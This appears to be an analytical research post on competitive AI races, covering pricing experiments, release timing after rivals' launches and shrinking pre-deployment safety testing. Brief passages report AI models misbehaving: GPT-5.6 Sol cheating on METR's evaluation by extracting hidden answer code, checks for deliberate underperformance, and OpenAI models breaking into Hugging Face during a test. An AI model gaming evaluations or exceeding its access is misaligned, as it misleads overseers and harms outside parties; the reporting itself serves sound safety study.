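Every player in the AI race experiment saw the score, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it changed their behavior. Testing that requires a comparison group that doesn't see the score. Armstrong and Collopy's pricing experiment included such a group, and found that 60% of subjects gave up profit once they saw that doing so was the only way to finish ahead.

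The 60% is probably too high as a general estimate. Armstrong and Collopy ran 23 versions with 1,016 subjects over about nine years. When the profit forecasts covered 20 years instead of five, 12% of subjects gave up profit with no information about a competitor, and 30% did so when giving it up would put them ahead. Armstrong and Collopy had no explanation for the drop. In the version where the lower price would inflict a heavy loss on the competitor, the share rose from 34% to 45%. Seeing a competitor's figures had an effect each time, but the size of the effect varied a lot.

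Subjects' explanations suggest that focusing on the competitor distracted them from their own profit. Of the 107 people who mentioned competitors when explaining their choice, 83% had chosen the smaller profit. One former employee of an international consulting firm wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors."

Management training doesn't seem to make people less likely to choose the smaller profit, and may make them more likely to. At one American business school, 38% of subjects with the least management education chose it, compared with 46% of the middle group and 55% of those with the most. The groups might have differed in other ways. In a separate comparison, some subjects read a passage advocating the experience curve, the idea that a company's costs fall as its total output grows, so it should cut prices to stay ahead of competitors. Of these, 59% chose the smaller profit,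 compared with 45% of a control group. A neutral description made no difference when separate groups were compared, though a few subjects who had already chosen changed their choice after reading it.

People behave similarly when the money is real. In a 1967 experiment by Messick and Thorngate, which Armstrong and Collopy describe, pairs of players repeatedly chose black or red to earn points worth money. If both chose black, each got 8 points. If both chose red, each got 5. If they chose differently, the player who chose red got only 2, but the other got 1. About a third of players chose red when they saw only their own earnings. When they also saw the other player's earnings, red made up nearly 90% of their last 20 choices. Some may have chosen red to protect themselves rather than to win, since black earned only 1 point against red.

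Later experiments mostly agree. Armstrong and Green describe a 2002 study by Arnett and Hunt, in which 56% of 365 business students gave up profit to harm a competitor, even though they were playing the firm's owner rather than an employee. In a 2005 study by Abramson and colleagues, executive MBA students ran competing health-insurance firms for eight weekly rounds. They were told to maximize profit, and their profits counted toward their grades. They still set lower prices when they could see competitors' profits, and even lower prices when they could also see market shares.

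In the pricing experiments, people gave up their own firm's profit to improve their rank. Lower prices are good for customers, so the experiments don't test whether people would harm the public to get ahead. But weakening safety testing to get ahead also means giving up something people should value. Much of the harm from weaker testing falls on other people, so a manager might plausibly give up safety more easily than profit.

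### Do competitive goals hurt real companies?

Armstrong and Collopy also scored the 20 large American companies whose pricing goals they had classified, from 1 for a company that cared only about high profits to 11 for one that cared only about increasing its market share. They compared these scores with the companies' return on investment in five nine-year periods from 1938 to 1982. The correlation was negative in every period, between −0.37 and −0.54, where −1 would mean that the company with the higher score always had the lower return. All four companies that aimed only at profit survived, while four of the six that aimed only at market share failed.

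This is suggestive but weak evidence that the goals caused the results. The companies came from different industries, and the ones that aimed only at market share included a steelmaker, a meatpacker and a can manufacturer, whose industries might have done badly whatever goals the companies set. Armstrong was one of the two people who scored the goals, although the second, who worked from a copy without the profit figures, nearly always agreed with him. "Failed" is a loose description, because it includes Gulf, which Chevron bought, and American Can, which left the canning business and changed its name.

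Reviewers were unconvinced for years. Some proposed other explanations for the laboratory results, and when new experiments didn't support those, some objected to laboratory experiments altogether. After Armstrong and Collopy added the data on companies, one reviewer objected that competition had changed too much since the 1950s for the results to apply. Armstrong and Green present these objections as resistance to an unwelcome finding. Their account is hardly neutral, since Armstrong co-wrote both papers, and the reviewer's point has some force for an industry as unusual as AI.

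Later field studies add evidence but don't settle the question. Franke, Armstrong and Vaclavik followed the same companies to 1997 and again found only negative correlations, but this wasn't an independent test because it reused the original sample. A 2001 study by Shrader looked at companies more like AI developers. In 176 foreign market entries by 70 young American technology companies, the companies that said in their share prospectuses that they aimed to lead their industry tended to be less profitable abroad. In contrast, Dawes found in 2000 that more competitor-oriented businesses reported better performance. But his measure also counted sensible habits such as keeping track of competitors, so his result is weak evidence about the goal of beating them.

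### From players to AI companies

More people have a say in an AI company's decisions than in a student's or an online player's. A board can stop a chief executive who wants to hurt a competitor at the company's own expense, and investors can object to the lost profit. But boards and investors may care about rank as well. In 1993, Armstrong and Collopy surveyed 72 managers at seminars in the United States, Argentina and Chile, and half agreed that their firm's main purpose was to be better than its competitors. The survey used a small convenience sample, but it gives little reason to expect that experienced managers will correct one another.

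The payoffs are a bigger obstacle to applying the AI race experiment, because a player could escape all risk by finishing behind, and could sometimes earn more by doing so deliberately. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who also chooses Unsafe for nine rounds will tie, and can expect only 6.8 units after allowing for the risk of a setback. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe afterwards will finish half a step behind and keep 16.6 units for certain.

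A developer can't escape a shared catastrophe by coming second, so it has one less reason to hold back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly argue that a firm may as well race if it would suffer from the disaster anyway. But a company that expects its rival to copy its risks would have more reason for caution if the rival's failure could hurt it too. The players' risks also affected nobody else, and some people who would gamble with their own £2 would presumably not gamble with the lives of strangers.

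Every player in the experiment also had one rival and won the prize by finishing ahead, and only the maximum private risk varied between groups. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a developer replaced a relative goal with an absolute one.

In a 2001 pricing simulation described by Armstrong and Green, Keil and colleagues gave 54 employees of multinational companies control of one product's price, while software secretly set the prices of the competing products. Some participants were told to maximize profit, and others were told only to do the best they could. Those without a profit goal tended to chase market share, and they earned less. In that simulation, giving people a definite goal of their own changed how they competed, even though the market was the same. But the goal was profit, and nobody's safety was at stake.

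An equivalent test for AI would still show players their rival's progress, but would pay some of them for reaching a set number of steps, whoever was ahead. A target of five steps would remove any need for speed, because every race lasts at least five rounds and a player could reach it by always choosing Safe. If the target were 12 steps, the race might well end before a careful player got there, and even a player with no rival would be tempted to choose Unsafe.

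## Do rivals' launches decide when a model is released?

Players in the AI race experiment could respond to a rival in the next round. A company can't train a new frontier model in a few weeks, but it can change the release date of one that is nearly finished. The best documented possible example is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out 23 days after Google's Gemini 3. The release dates and scores below come from the research organization Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of capability.

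| Date | Event | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 | 149.8 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 |
| 1 December 2025 | Altman sends the "code red" memo | |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 153.8 |

OpenAI's release of a successor to GPT-5.1 looks like a reaction to Gemini 3 Pro, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. GPT-5.1 had been out for five days when Gemini 3 Pro beat it by 3.6 points. OpenAI released the successor 28 days after GPT-5.1, whereas 98 days had passed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But in early 2026 OpenAI again released two models 28 days apart, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before GPT-5.4, so anyone looking for a rival's launch to explain that date could have found one too.

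### The memo and the launch date

In *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, Jacobs (2025) reports that Altman's memo raised ChatGPT from "code orange" to "code red", OpenAI's highest level of urgency. Altman encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to ChatGPT and announced a daily call for the people responsible for improving it. OpenAI would postpone work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman also wrote that a new reasoning model, due the following week, was ahead of Google's latest Gemini model on internal and industry benchmarks.

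These details come from press accounts of a leaked memo. Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT* credits the list of postponed products to The Wall Street Journal and says that The Information also reported on the memo and that OpenAI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, posted publicly that evening that OpenAI was focusing on making the product more capable, intuitive and personal, but his post doesn't confirm the list of postponed products or the comparison with Gemini.

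Google's pressure on OpenAI also began before Gemini 3. According to Jacobs, Google reported that Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. ChatGPT was still well ahead, with more than 800 million users a week, but the earlier code orange suggests that OpenAI was already worried about the product. The launch of Gemini 3 may have added to that worry.

The memo doesn't show that OpenAI moved GPT-5.2's release date. By 1 December the company already expected to release a new model the following week, so the code red can't have started the work on it. If OpenAI hurried the model because of Gemini 3, it probably decided to do so in the 13 days before the memo. The Verge's unnamed sources and the executive quoted by Fortune disagreed about whether OpenAI had hurried it. The model was in development for many months, but OpenAI could still have cut the last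 weeks short.

The Tech Trenches newsletter *When Announcements Replace Innovation* claims that GPT-5.2 came out two to three weeks ahead of schedule. That would put the original date between Christmas Day and New Year's Day, an odd time for a major launch. The newsletter also dates GPT-5.1 to 24 November, 11 days after its actual release, so its claim about GPT-5.2 deserves little weight.

The evidence that Gemini 3 delayed some of OpenAI's other products is stronger than the evidence that it sped up GPT-5.2. The memo reportedly named the products that would be delayed, but no public document gives GPT-5.2's original release date. A rival's launch can plausibly speed up some releases and delay others, because a company that assigns more people to the threatened product has fewer left for everything else.

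After DeepSeek released R1, Altman said more directly that a rival can affect OpenAI's schedule, promising to "pull up some releases." But he didn't name any models in the post, so outsiders can't compare the promise with what the company did.

### What does a developer lose by falling behind?

A developer has commercial reasons to answer a rival quickly. Anthropic described some of them in its IPO prospectus (Form S-1), filed publicly on 26 October 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the previous quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and that the five largest customers account for about a quarter of the total. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's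 business* that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

Anthropic's costs are much harder to cut. Yeni Şafak puts the company's commitments since late 2025 to rent chips and servers at $417 billion or more. Anthropic must pay these regardless of business conditions, so losing customers to a rival's better model would reduce its revenue but not these payments.

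The 80% figure shows that customers adopt new models quickly, but not that they would switch to a rival's models. Epoch AI's table includes six Claude models released between 24 November 2025 and 9 June 2026. A monopolist that replaced its models that often would also earn most of its revenue from recent ones.

Anthropic connects its releases to competition with rivals. In an earlier draft of its prospectus, the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to remain competitive, according to a Reuters account relayed in the Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also warns in the public filing that its safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors without similar constraints.

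But companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is therefore good evidence that the company sees a conflict between safety and keeping up, but it isn't a forecast of how many weeks or dollars the company expects to give up for safety. Commercial pressure also didn't decide everything, since Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

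According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is one blogger's summary of a long legal document, and a company selling shares has reason to present its plan as essential. But if Anthropic does believe this, it must keep up with its rivals in automating research, where a lead could build on itself, as well as match their latest models.

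Automating AI research could make it harder to delay a release for safety. According to CBS News, Anthropic acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes a similar warning that using AI to speed up research may make capabilities advance faster than the company can develop and check its safety measures. Anthropic would then have to choose between holding back finished models and releasing them with less preparation, while its rivals faced the same choice.

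Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI looks likely to run out of money because one model is a few weeks late. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Their managers can accept some delay, even if they dislike its effect on growth.

### How often does the lead change?

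Epoch AI counts 17 models that led its index after GPT-4, from February 2024 to June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, compared with 352 days for GPT-4. Some of them replaced a model from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, which makes it sound as though a different company took the lead each time.

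Counting companies gives a very different result. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI led from June 2025 to June 2026 except for the 23 days between the releases of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Altman declared his code red during those 23 days.

The lead was often tiny, though. GPT-5.2 scored 0.3 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, and the range of uncertainty around each score is more than nine points wide. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro also led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in June 2026. Without OpenAI's Pro models, which are more powerful versions of its standard ones, Anthropic would have led for a week in April and again from 9 June. Epoch AI calculated these scores in retrospect, so managers didn't have these figures when they chose their release dates.

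A company that insists on being first may therefore react to differences too small to measure reliably. Customers have less reason to care about them, unless the new model is also cheaper or noticeably better at their own work. Companies can also compete on price without releasing anything. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, according to Yeni Şafak, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

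### OpenAI's revenue after GPT-6

Sales figures from late 2026 offer some evidence of how a model's reception affects its developer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled. Annualized revenue, which projects recent business over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. One unnamed source put this nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter.

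That implies an outlook of roughly $62 billion. The gap of $12 billion a year is about $230 million a week in revenue, which suggests how much may depend on customers' response to a model. This figure doesn't measure the cost of releasing a model a week late, and the company would have had to spend some of the revenue on serving the extra customers.

The report's sources largely blame OpenAI's stalled revenue on the lackluster debut of GPT-6.2, but the timing only partly fits. When thezvi wrote about Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, he was still waiting for the GPT-6.2 versions of OpenAI's Astra and Sol models, so their reception can't explain why revenue failed to grow for most of October. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available, and OpenAI had withdrawn its planned GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. OpenAI may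 have suffered first because it had no new model to sell, and later because GPT-6.2 disappointed.

Spending on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, seems to have followed how well the models were received. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal chart based on OpenRouter data. OpenAI's share of business spending, compared with Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6's release, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's customers can change models very easily, so they probably switch faster than the wider market.

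Anthropic's growth also slowed when customers liked its models less. Its revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, after growing by 145% in the quarter before. thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to others, although he also mentions possible seasonal effects and customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps their data from its Fable model. GPT-6 can explain only part of the slowdown, because OpenAI released it in the last month of the quarter. Growth of 45% every quarter would still more than quadruple a company's revenue in a year. Being behind seems to have slowed Anthropic's growth, but existing customers didn't leave in large numbers.

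OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed flat at about $50 billion between September and November. Media reports in late September had mistakenly put it at about $70 billion, which would have meant a fall of nearly 30% to the $50 billion reported for November. In October, the Financial Times found from documents OpenAI had shared with its financial backers that the September figure was close to $50 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave about the same figure in a November interview.

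Accounts differ on where the $70 billion came from. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors took a $40 billion estimate from August and added the 70% growth OpenAI had told them about, which makes $68 billion. A source in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) says the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make the company easier to compare with Anthropic. Business Today also reports that investors had applied Anthropic's accounting methods to OpenAI. So an attempt to compare the two companies seems to have contributed to the error.

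Investors, like customers, punish slow growth, but their reaction is harder to connect to a company's rank. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) reports that Nasdaq futures fell by 2.6% after the December news. OpenAI had already lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Yet prospective investors had also cut Anthropic's valuation, from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion by late October, when thezvi thought Anthropic had the best model. General worries about AI stocks affected both companies.

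### Why launches in the same week prove little

Developers often release models within days of one another, but that timing alone doesn't show that one launch prompted the next. They release so many models that some launches would fall close together anyway. In September 2026, ten Chinese companies launched 16 models, according to a tabulation by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited by NDTV. NDTV adds that major American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants that month.

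Suppose a developer's rivals make ten launches in 30 days, and no developer times its launches in response to another's. Rivals then launch once every three days on average, so the seven days from three days before the developer's own launch to three days after it should contain 7/3, or about 2.3, rival launches. If the launches fall at random, the chance that this period contains none is e^(−7/3), or about 10%. The developer therefore has about a 90% chance of launching within three days of a rival by coincidence.

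The same formula gives these chances for other cases:

| Rival launches in 30 days | Same day | Within one day | Within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 39% | 69% |
| 10 | 28% | 63% | 90% |
| 26, close to the count for China and the United States together | 58% | 93% | 99.8% |

Counting how many of a developer's releases fall within three days of a rival's is a weak test of whether the developer times them to rivals' launches. With ten rival launches, 90% of the releases would meet that standard by chance, so deliberately timing every one would raise the share by only 10 percentage points, to 100%. A longer list of rivals makes the test weaker, since almost any date will then fall near a launch.

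Launches on the same day are a little more informative, but they can also happen by chance. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, but each company released models on at least six dates between 13 November 2025 and 9 June 2026. If two companies each picked six weekdays at random from that period, they would share at least one about 22% of the time. With several other developers in the market, some pair of companies will probably share a date.

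Companies may also release models at similar times for shared reasons. They buy similar chips, so a new generation of hardware can let several of them finish larger models in the same season. A conference can lead them to announce things in the same week. A company may also want a new product to show investors before a funding round or share sale, or it may release a model because the model is ready.

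Several of these reasons could apply to the release of Claude Opus 5.5. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Anthropic launched it after GPT-6 Astra, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to slow the release of new capabilities. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it may have finished the model on a schedule it had set months earlier. We can't tell from the order of the two launches which reason mattered.

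### What would show a reaction

For GPT-5.2, the most useful evidence would be OpenAI's release schedules from before 18 November 2025 and from a week or two later. If the release date had moved without a technical reason, Gemini 3 would be the most likely cause. Messages between managers could show whether they discussed Gemini 3. Sworn testimony would also help, because an executive speaking to a reporter has a reason to deny that a rival dictates the company's schedule, and an unnamed source may have motives of their own.

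An event study could compare, across many launches, how often developers release models soon after a rival's launch and how often they release them at other times. This comparison is essential because a developer that releases models frequently will often release one soon after a rival's launch by chance. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI released a new numbered model every 52 days on average, excluding the Pro and smaller versions. If Google had launched Gemini 3 on a random day in that period, OpenAI's next model would have followed within 23 days, as GPT-5.2 did, about 44% of the time. A gap that short was therefore quite likely to occur by chance.

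The study would need many more cases, and companies don't lose the lead often enough to supply them quickly. It would also have to account for early launches. A developer that hears about a rival's model in advance may try to launch first, as OpenAI could have done when it released GPT-5.1 five days before Gemini 3. A study that looked only at the days after a rival's launch would miss this reaction, or even count it as evidence that the developer hadn't reacted. Launches that surprised competitors would make a better test.

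Researchers could more easily tell whether a release was a reaction to a rival's launch or had another cause if developers published when they finished training each model and when they first planned to release it. A new generation of chips should make several companies finish training at around the same time, but it gives them no reason to shorten the wait between training and release. If that wait became shorter whenever a rival had just launched a better model, but not before conferences or funding rounds, there would be much stronger evidence that rivals influence release dates.

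## Does a close race reduce safety testing and spending?

A developer uses part of the wait between finishing a model and releasing it to test whether the model is dangerous. If a rival's launch shortens that wait, it could shorten the tests too. But the number of days is only part of what matters. A developer can test more or less thoroughly in the same two weeks, spend more or less on safety research all year round, and give its safety staff more or less authority to delay a release. Outsiders can see some of this, but not much:

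| | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time for tests | When some outside testers got access | How long the developer's own staff spent testing |
| Depth of tests | The methods and access that testers and system cards describe | Tests that the developer skipped or didn't publish |
| Money and computing power for safety research | Occasional pledges | Budgets, and who actually got the chips |
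| Authority to delay | Delays that the developer announces | Requests for a delay that managers refused |

### From six months to a few days

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in March 2023, while testers of o3 had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The lost time could matter, because TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) reports that GPT-4's testers found some concerning capabilities only after two months.

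OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The contrast between six months and a few days is probably exaggerated, because it compares GPT-4's whole testing period with the shortest periods that o3's testers reported. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had three weeks with o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. That was still short enough that METR warned more thorough evaluations would probably reveal more capabilities or risks, as quoted in Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*.

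The blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen checked only part of it, so some entries could be wrong. METR confirms the entry for GPT-4.5, which it received a week before release.

| Model | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
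| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various experts | About 7 months from the start of recruitment to release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months before release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (15 days in OpenAI's system card) |
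| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI's testing periods drop sharply after GPT-4o, but the earlier and later figures measure different things. The count for GPT-4 starts when OpenAI began recruiting experts. GPT-4o's testers worked on successive versions while OpenAI was still training the model, and continued for more than a month after its release. Most of the later figures count the days one organization spent with a nearly finished model.

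The time outside testers get with AI models has not steadily declined since early 2025. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week to three, stayed at three, and then fell to two. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell, but CAISI, the American government's testing center, had one week each for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The short testing periods are more worrying than the trend. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Among the disclosed periods since the start of 2025, only METR's access to GPT-5 could have met that standard. It began 20 business days before the release, although METR's evaluation took only three weeks. Many developers haven't disclosed any testing period, so periods across the industry could be longer or shorter than the disclosed ones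 suggest.

In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios doesn't give the number of testers, name the models or include any company's reply on this point. The complaint fits the short periods in the table, but it doesn't measure how much testing time the industry has lost.

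### What testers can do in the time

Testers can learn more in one week with full access to a model than in three weeks with a restricted version. According to Axios, researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits, so they can't run large evaluations before the release. A developer could ease this problem without moving the release date.

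Testers may also receive a different version from the one released to the public. METR tested an earlier version of o3, and a former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times that testing earlier versions was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the versions were "basically identical". Still, giving testers an unfinished model is the easiest way to give them more time. OpenAI says its support for outside testers includes early access and versions with fewer safeguards.

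The Financial Times had a more serious complaint about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialized material. Testers fine-tune a model to find out how dangerous it could become if someone set out to misuse it, for example to develop a biological weapon. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the newspaper reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI pointed out that no standard requires fine-tuning and said that it documents its methods openly. A developer that skips this kind of test may miss a dangerous capability, even if it spends weeks on other tests.

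METR's tests of OpenAI's models have in some ways become more thorough. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two additions for GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR had access to the final model, a version without its guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning.

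Even so, METR (2026) couldn't robustly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it threw out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, relying partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

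A few more weeks with the same tasks probably wouldn't have fixed this. METR needed long tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and good new tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that customers had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. So as models improve, testing can become less thorough even if a developer's testing budget and schedule stay the same.

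Testers also depend on the developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it also says the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

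### Late and missing system cards

Several developers released models in 2025 before telling the public how they had tested them. According to Swan, Google published its system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model wasn't cutting-edge. xAI had not published one for Grok 3 by about mid-2025. Swan calls Meta's card for Llama 4 vague.

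A late card may mean only that Google was slow to write up tests it had finished on time. But customers and outside researchers couldn't check the results before the model was in use, and a developer that can publish whenever it likes has less reason to finish the work before a launch.

The developers had only voluntary commitments to publish these cards. Since January 2026, California's law SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI published cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, from which miclchen quotes, but both companies had usually published cards before the law too. Testing whether the law made a difference would require a count of late and missing cards across all developers in 2025 and 2026, and no such count seems to exist. The law also sets no minimum testing time, so a developer could test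 a model for only three days and still comply by publishing its report on time.

### Money, computing power and staff

No frontier developer regularly publishes comparable figures for the money, computing power and staff it devotes to safety research, so outsiders cannot tell whether these have fallen as the race has become closer.

The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk every year as the total grew. In May 2024 both leaders of the team left and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests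 for chips. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. That was one former employee's estimate for one kind of safety work, and it is weak evidence of OpenAI's staffing today. Leike's remark suggests that products competed with safety research for resources, but a company with no close rival might also favor its products.

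EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics*, a page on a machine-written wiki, claims that the industry spends 10,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety. It gets this ratio by dividing $100 billion of yearly investment in AI capabilities by $10 million of public funding for safety. But the $10 million excludes what developers themselves spend on safety, so the ratio can't show their priorities.

Even with better accounts, it would be unclear what counts as safety spending. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can reduce the risk of accidents and also make the product easier to sell, so two developers with identical projects could report very different safety budgets. The economic model in the Harris School of Public Policy article avoids this problem by assuming that money a firm spends on speed is unavailable for safety, but in a real company some spending may serve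 both.

### Who can delay a release?

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. It decided that the experiments it needed would take significant time, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Anthropic may have had good evidence of its own that the model was safe enough, but it did not delay the launch to give Apollo more time.

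Developers do sometimes delay their own work for safety. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. These decisions meant a real delay for a company in a close race, and they are good evidence that OpenAI's managers can put safety ahead of speed after a serious incident. Outsiders can't tell from them whether a safety team could have obtained the same two-week pause without such an incident, against the wishes of the people in charge of the product.

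A delay during training may also do more good than one just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a capable model with harmful aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, the time between the end of training and the launch matters less than it used to, and outside testers should start much earlier.

### The claim that competition cut testing by 40 to 60%

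The wiki page by EA Crux Project also claims that competition has shortened safety evaluations by 40 to 60% across the major developers since 2023. It attributes the figure to RAND, an American research institute, and presents it as independent support for the wiki's own table. In that table, the time for a red-team assessment, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, falls from 8–12 weeks to 2–4 weeks. The table's stated source is another page of the same wiki.

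The two sets of figures don't agree. The table gives reductions of 68% to 87%, all larger than 60%. Some of the percentages also don't match the table's own numbers. A fall from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks is a cut of about 64% at the midpoints, but the table gives 68–70%.

The link for the RAND claim leads to a report from Extending Russia, a project RAND (2019) carried out for the US Army, so it can't contain a measurement of what has happened since 2023. RAND has also published a paper on the race to AGI, but it describes the paper's purpose as comparing strategies in a mathematical model, so the paper is unlikely to contain a survey of testing times. Unless someone produces the document and the data behind it, the 40 to 60% figure remains unsupported.

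### Would testing have become shorter anyway?

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, and some of them were in a position to know. But Swan quotes one o3 tester who said that OpenAI wanted to release the model faster "because there is more demand for it". Demand would put some of that pressure on a company even if it had no rivals.

Automation could shorten testing without making it worse. In the earlier invented example, tests that found faults twice as fast would reduce the best testing time from 6.4 weeks to 4.6 and halve the remaining expected loss. Automation helps less if it only speeds up routine tests, because people still have to think of dangers that nobody has written a test for.

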